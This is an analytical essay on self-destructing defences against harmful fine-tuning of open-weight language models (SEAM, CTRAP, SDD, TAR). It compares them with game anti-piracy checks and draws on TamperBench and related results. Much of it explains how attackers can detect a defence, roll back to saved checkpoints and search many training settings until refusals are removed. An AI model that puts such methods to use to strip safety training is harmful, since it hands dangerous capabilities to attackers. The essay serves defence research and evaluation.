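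Training a model with CTRAP took 2.8 times as long as ordinary training and needed 6.72 gigabytes of extra memory, though the developer does this only once, before release. SDD needs only ordinary fine-tuning on its 8,000 pairs.

All these results come from the designers' own tests on models with at most nine billion parameters. Wang and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test SEAM on very large models.

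### How soon the damage appears

In a game, the delay between tampering and failure may be a number of minutes or function calls. For these models, it is better to count how far fine-tuning has moved the weights. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps gives a rough measure, and it accounts for several of SEAM's results on Llama2-7B quite well:

| Learning rate | Steps | Product | Ability afterwards |
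|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 2,500 | 0.0025 | 45.5 |
| 0.00005 | 250 | 0.0125 | 42.7 |
| 0.000005 | 2,500 | 0.0125 | 40.5 |
| 0.000001 | 12,500 | 0.0125 | 39.2 |
| 0.0001 | 250 | 0.025 | 25.8 |
| 0.000001 | 50,000 | 0.05 | 25.7 |

The three attacks whose learning rate multiplied by number of steps was 0.0125 left the model with similar abilities, although the longest had fifty times as many steps as the shortest. An attacker who lowers the learning rate postpones the collapse but needs correspondingly more steps to move the weights as far. As the product rises, the model loses about ten points gradually, then drops to the level of guessing somewhere between 0.0125 and 0.025.

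SEAM therefore falls between an immediate crash and a delayed failure. The damage begins with the first harmful steps but takes a while to become severe. The same update that teaches the model a harmful answer also damages it, whereas *Year of the Dragon* and Winboard use a separate check that sets a flag for other code to read later. Oishi and Matsumoto's method is similar to SEAM in that a program uses its own checksum to write its instructions, so a cracker finds no separate response to remove.

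CTRAP's collapse is also gradual, according to Yi and colleagues, but customers of the hosted service can't send the model requests until fine-tuning ends. With 500 examples in batches of 10 and 20 passes through the data, the provider runs 1,000 steps, and any collapse is complete by then. For SDD, Chen and colleagues report general ability only at the end of an attack, so it isn't clear how quickly that ability declines.

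### How visible the damage is

The early damage from SEAM is easy to overlook. A model whose benchmark score has fallen from 50.8 to 47.9 still writes normally, and someone chatting with it would probably notice nothing. FADE's slight loss of accuracy was just as easy to miss. After a collapse, the failure is obvious because the model may produce a page of stray punctuation or repeat the word "error" two hundred times.

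CTRAP's formula only requires a fixed token, so Yi and colleagues could have chosen one less conspicuous than "error", which looks like a message. As with the fairy in *Year of the Dragon*, an attacker who sees it may guess that the failure is deliberate, although they can't search the weights for the word and trace it to a check.

SDD is easy to notice before any attack. A model protected by SEAM or CTRAP refuses harmful requests in the usual way, so an attacker can't recognize the defence from its answers. A model protected by SDD responds to the same requests with coffee recipes or biographies of novelists, so one harmful question reveals that something is unusual. Chen and colleagues also made a version that first states that it refuses for ethical reasons and is giving an irrational answer. This is more responsible towards ordinary users, but it makes the defence even more obvious.

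The collapse is hard to reverse by training. Wang and colleagues took a collapsed SEAM model with an ability score of 24.5 and fine-tuned it for 50 passes on 10,000 examples, using ordinary data, harmful data and a mixture of the two. The best result was 25.8. They argue that a full repair might cost as much as training a new model from scratch. But an attacker who downloaded the weights doesn't need to repair the model, because they still have the original file.

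## TamperBench and what a collapsing model tells the person fine-tuning it

When a game crashes as soon as a check detects tampering, the cracker learns that the check exists, where it is and which change triggered it. Someone who fine-tunes a self-destructing model until it collapses can usually infer that it has a defence, and can easily find out which training run triggered it and when. The collapse reveals much less about where in the weights the defence is, but the attacker may not need to know that.

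### Recognizing a deliberate collapse

Harmful fine-tuning normally reduces a model's general ability only slightly, but the strongest attacks by Wang and colleagues left SEAM models performing at the level of guessing. An attacker who sees such a large drop therefore has good reason to suspect a defence.

Fine-tuning can also ruin a model that has no defence against tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the ordinary Qwen3-8B on harmful examples. In the run that made it most harmful, its score on MMLU-Pro fell from 59 to 18 percent. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10 percent. They also read ten answers from each of several models, and judged five of the ten from an untampered Qwen3-4B incoherent. Incoherent answers may therefore come from a defence, from careless training or from a model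 that was never very reliable.

An attacker whose model collapses after fine-tuning can check whether the training settings caused it by repeating the run with harmless examples. If only the harmful run does damage, the settings aren't the cause. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a SEAM model on ordinary data, it scored 51.5, about the same as before. Harmful data with the same settings lowered the score to 42.7.

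Comparing the model with an undefended copy would also work, but an attacker who had that copy could use it instead. The SEAM, CTRAP and SDD papers all report experiments on models that anyone can download without the defence. A developer who wanted real protection would have to release only the defended version.

An attacker may also be able to detect a defence like SEAM before the model collapses. Anyone with the weights can compute the gradients for harmful and ordinary examples and check whether they point in roughly opposite directions. Checksum routines had a similar weakness, since a cracker could find them in an untampered copy of the program.

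### Finding the run and the moment

The attacker knows which training run ruined the model because they started it. To find out when in the run the damage happened, they can save checkpoints along the way and test each one. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) did this with several defended models in *A Few Steps Further*, measuring harmfulness and ability at 21 checkpoints in each run. They call the results cost curves. If ability only ever falls, an attacker can find the drop in at most five tests instead of 21 by testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the drop, and so on.

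The training loss may not reveal the collapse. A diagram by Zloczower and colleagues shows how self-destruction should work, with the loss on harmful examples falling while the loss on ordinary tasks rises. An attacker who watches only the loss on harmful examples could think the run is going well, but they can easily measure the loss on some ordinary text too, or read a few answers.

SEAM's ability scores depended mostly on how far training had moved the weights, so an attacker who has seen one collapse can estimate when a slower or faster run will collapse.

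A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service learns less. The provider decides whether they can see the loss or intermediate checkpoints, so they may get only the finished model, and they pay for every attempt.

### No address to find

A cracker looks for the address of a check to overwrite it. A self-destructing model has no clear counterpart to that address, because the defence is part of the same weights the model uses to read and write. Wang and colleagues report that the gradients opposed each other in every part of the model they plotted, but they plotted only a few groups of weights, all from the middle of the model, and reduced the gradients to two dimensions. They also left out the direction in which the gradients differed most, because it separated harmful from ordinary examples even in the undefended model.

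The closest thing to a test of location seems to be an experiment that froze the middle layers, which researchers often regard as critical, so that fine-tuning could change only the others. The table compares this experiment with the ordinary attack at the same five strengths.

| Strength of attack | Ability, all layers trained | Ability, middle layers frozen | Harmfulness, middle layers frozen |
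|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 47.9 | 49.3 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 42.7 | 45.1 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 39.3 | 42.5 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 25.8 | 37.3 | 6.4 |
| 5 (strongest) | 26.6 | 25.4 | 0.0 |

Freezing the middle layers delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, so the defence isn't confined to those layers. It is harder to tell how much of the defence is there, because freezing layers also reduces the total change to the model, which could delay a collapse wherever the defence is.

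Wang and colleagues suggest that harmfulness stayed low because training the remaining layers is a poor way to make a model harmful. Testing this would require freezing the same layers in an undefended model. They apparently didn't do this, since their figures for the undefended model are identical to those for the ordinary attack.

They also tried LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Attaching the added weights to more parts of the model lowered its ability further, from 48.6 to 45.3 in one attack and from 47.7 to 43.6 in another. This fits a defence spread through the model, although here too the more damaging attack changed more of the model.

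Neither experiment included an attempt to find the weights responsible for the defence and remove them while leaving the rest intact. It isn't clear that this is possible, or that an attacker would need to do it, since they can instead look for a way to train the model without triggering the defence.

### A saved copy as a way back

Retraining a collapsed SEAM model recovers almost none of its ability, but an attacker can load the last good checkpoint instead, or remove the added weights if they used LoRA. Either way, they lose only the computing time spent on the discarded training. A software cracker loses about as little by restoring the original program, whereas a cheater banned by Activision has to find another account.

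Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse doesn't in itself give the attacker a harmful model. In most of the tests of SEAM, a model that hadn't yet collapsed still refused harmful requests. The checkpoint only lets the attacker try again with little effort, so the protection depends on how many attempts the attacker needs.

### Forty tries at each attack

TamperBench measures how well open-weight models resist an attacker who can keep trying. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with up to eight billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences added by other researchers. The team tampered with models in nine ways. Six used harmful fine-tuning and two used harmless fine-tuning, which can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. The ninth altered the model's internal activity while it ran.

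For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings, using the results so far to choose the next. With 21 models and 8 fine-tuning attacks, that came to 6,720 runs. Hossain and colleagues didn't run a search for the attack on internal activity, because each run took seven or eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning run.

TamperBench scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which rates whether an answer complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is. It measures ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro. A run counts only if the model loses no more than 10 percent of its original MMLU-Pro score, so a model that starts at 45 percent must keep at least 40.5 percent. For each of the 21 models, the most harmful run that met this limit scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT.

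The limit on lost ability excludes collapsed runs, just as a cracker discards a patch that crashes the game. If 39 runs ruin the model and one produces a capable model that complies with harmful requests, the attacker keeps that one. If only 5 percent of settings give a usable model, 40 random tries have an 87 percent chance of producing at least one, by the same calculation used for clean runs of the Android apps. A defence that ruins the model in nearly every attack may therefore still protect it poorly.

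A determined attacker might do better than these results suggest. The search program tried only to maximize harmfulness, and Hossain and colleagues applied the ability limit afterwards, so collapses didn't steer the search away from the settings that caused them. On the other hand, 560 questions give a rather noisy measure of ability, so some runs near the limit may have passed by luck. By the formula used for FADE's rifle, reliably detecting a fall from 45 to 40.5 percent takes about 1,490 questions for each model, or fewer if both answer the same ones.

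### How SDD and TAR did

Of SDD, SEAM and CTRAP, Hossain and colleagues tested only SDD. It was one of seven defences they applied to each of three models to make a second set of 21 models. On two of the three, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the SDD version's average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's.

Hossain and colleagues checked that a faulty copy of SDD didn't explain this result. SDD had little effect when they built it with the learning rate its designers had published, so they used one 40 times higher. They then repeated one of the designers' experiments and got roughly similar results, with the model resisting the smallest attack and losing ability under larger ones. SDD could therefore make a model collapse under a fixed attack, but it gave little protection once the attacker could try many settings and ignore the failures. It might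 work better on Llama 2, which its designers had used.

TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, simulates harmful fine-tuning during training to teach a model to keep refusing afterwards, not to make it collapse. In the first set of models, the worst harmfulness score was 0.76 with TAR and 0.88 without a defense. But TAR had badly damaged the model before any attack, leaving it with a score of only 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. The score was low partly because the model often failed to give the letter of its chosen answer, but grading the answers by their content raised the score only to 24 percent.

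This shows a weakness in the 10 percent limit. The limit compares each tampered model with the same model before tampering, so the TAR version could count as capable with a score of 16.2 percent. Its worst harmfulness score, about 0.76, is therefore weak evidence that an attacker would get much useful help from it.

Some defences did better against a weaker attack that used less training and mostly harmless data, which is closer to what a hosted service might allow. When Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Full-strength LoRA fine-tuning still produced harmfulness scores of at least 0.82 against every version of the two defences they tuned.

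### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested CTRAP, SDD and four other defences. They continued the same harmful training for longer, without searching for better settings. Six defences, four models and three attack strengths gave 72 runs. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1-8B, under the strongest attack, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended model.

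They say this is because each defence assumes a limited attacker. CTRAP, for example, simulates a single harmful step. The developer can't add anything after release, while the attacker can see the finished model and then decide how long to train.

A rise in harmfulness doesn't necessarily mean that a self-destructing model's defence has failed, since the attacker also needs the model to stay useful. In several of the 72 runs, harmfulness rose only as general ability fell. Another defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models. But an attacker can use any of the 21 checkpoints from a run, not just the last, and the best one may come before the model has lost most of its ability.

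### When the information doesn't help

The designers of these defences could reply that this information is useful only if some fine-tuning run succeeds. A cracker who has found a check can overwrite it, but someone who knows exactly when a model collapsed still has to find another way to train it, and there may not be one.

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM against an attacker who knows how it works. The attacker trained the model on harmful examples while trying to undo the opposition between the gradients, and the model collapsed sooner. At the second-lowest strength, ability fell to 35.5, compared with 42.7 in the ordinary attack. At the next strength up, it fell to 25.6, compared with 39.3. Harmfulness never rose above 8.2 out of 100. Wang and colleagues suggest that training can't easily retrace how the defence had changed the model. Adding random noise to the gradients didn't help the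 attacker either. They report that SEAM withstood all their adaptive fine-tuning attacks, including the one with frozen layers.

This is a reasonable defence of SEAM, but those tests covered far fewer settings than TamperBench's searches, and a few of Wang and colleagues' other attacks had met the team's own threshold for success. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained their own SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then fine-tuned it for harm. Their attack succeeded on 73.4 percent of harmful requests, compared with 76.6 percent for the undefended model. Their different training data may have weakened SEAM, and the figure doesn't measure how much general ability the model kept. They also found that such defences are weak against attacks without fine-tuning.

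### What a late or hidden failure would be

A game's protection can delay a failure until someone plays because it keeps running after the cracker has finished, but a model's weights stop changing when fine-tuning ends. Simply postponing the model's collapse until late in training would therefore help the attacker, who could stop before it happens and keep a working harmful model.

To be useful, a delayed failure would have to appear while people are using the model. The model might do well in short tests and then go wrong in long conversations or on certain subjects, much as *Titan Quest* ran normally until the player left the first cave. The failure could also stay hidden if the model wrote fluently and did well on benchmarks but got some of its dangerous answers wrong.

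Even a small loss of accuracy could matter. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right 90 percent of the time. If per-step accuracy falls to 90 percent, the whole answer is right only 35 percent of the time, although most of it still looks competent. The attacker could no longer rely on a quick automatic test after each of 40 runs. They would have to check the answers against other sources or try them out.

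TamperBench shows why an attacker who tests only for compliance could fail to notice that a model is damaged. The damaged Qwen3-8B complied with harmful requests after losing most of its score on MMLU-Pro. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced Llama models to between 7 and 9 percent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, no better than guessing. After malicious attacks, those models still had average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70. The harmfulness measure, StrongREJECT, rates how specific and convincing an answer is as well as whether the model complies, so even a fairly careful measure can give high scores to a model that has lost much of its ability.

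A general test of ability could miss a narrower failure. When a tampered model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10 percent, its results in mathematics, conversation and instruction-following usually fell too. But Hossain and colleagues found no such link with LAB-Bench, a test of skills used in biology research. If a response to tampering damaged only those skills, the MMLU-Pro score might barely change, and TamperBench would then count the run as a successful attack.

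Even without a tampering defence, fine-tuning can accidentally make a model fail badly in one respect while it still passes the usual tests. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes models that began revealing private details in unrelated situations after harmless fine-tuning, for example on emotional support conversations. These models still did well on standard tests of safety and ability.

A brief search of papers since June 2025 found no proposal for a defence that deliberately fails late or in secret. Zloczower and colleagues' survey doesn't describe one either. It covers fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025, and classes only SEAM, CTRAP and SDD as self-destructing. A designer could start from CTRAP's formula, which lets them choose what the model does after a simulated harmful step, and train the model to give plausible wrong answers instead of repeating "error". It is unclear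 whether those wrong answers would stay confined to harmful requests.

### Who else would get the wrong answers

People who fine-tune a model for honest purposes have the most to lose from a hidden failure. In TamperBench, even harmless fine-tuning made models more willing to answer harmful requests, so a customer could accidentally move the weights towards what a defence guards against and trigger it. The designers' own tests found few such false positives. When one does occur, a company whose model starts producing stray punctuation will notice before using it and can go back to a checkpoint. If the model instead gives slightly wrong drug doses, the company may not find out until a patient has relied on one.

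Hidden failures could mislead safety evaluators, who may fine-tune a model for harm themselves to find out how dangerous it could become after release. If the model visibly collapsed, they would know that the run couldn't show them this. After a hidden failure, they might conclude that the model knows little about a dangerous subject when another attack would bring that knowledge out. The developer could tell them what to look for, as Insomniac told its testers, but that information might not reach outside evaluators, and it might reach attackers.

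These defences make a model somewhat less useful to ordinary users, even if nobody tampers with it. Kuo and colleagues found that their SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 2.6 percent of harmless requests, compared with 0.1 percent for the undefended model, and scored 63 percent on MMLU instead of 68. Wang and colleagues had earlier measured a similar loss on a Llama 3 model of the same size, whose combined ability score fell from 61.5 to 55.2. Users can at least see a refusal and try another model.

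People who download a tampered model would have no warning if its answers were quietly wrong. An attacker could publish it as a version that never refuses, and many users would know nothing about the defence, like those who installed a repackaged Android app. Some would ask it about medicines or household chemicals. In *Operation Flashpoint*, a hidden fault made players miss their targets, but a wrong answer about chemicals could injure the user or someone else in the house. For models that anyone can download, a visible collapse therefore seems the better choice, even though it lets the attacker quickly tell whether each run has worked.
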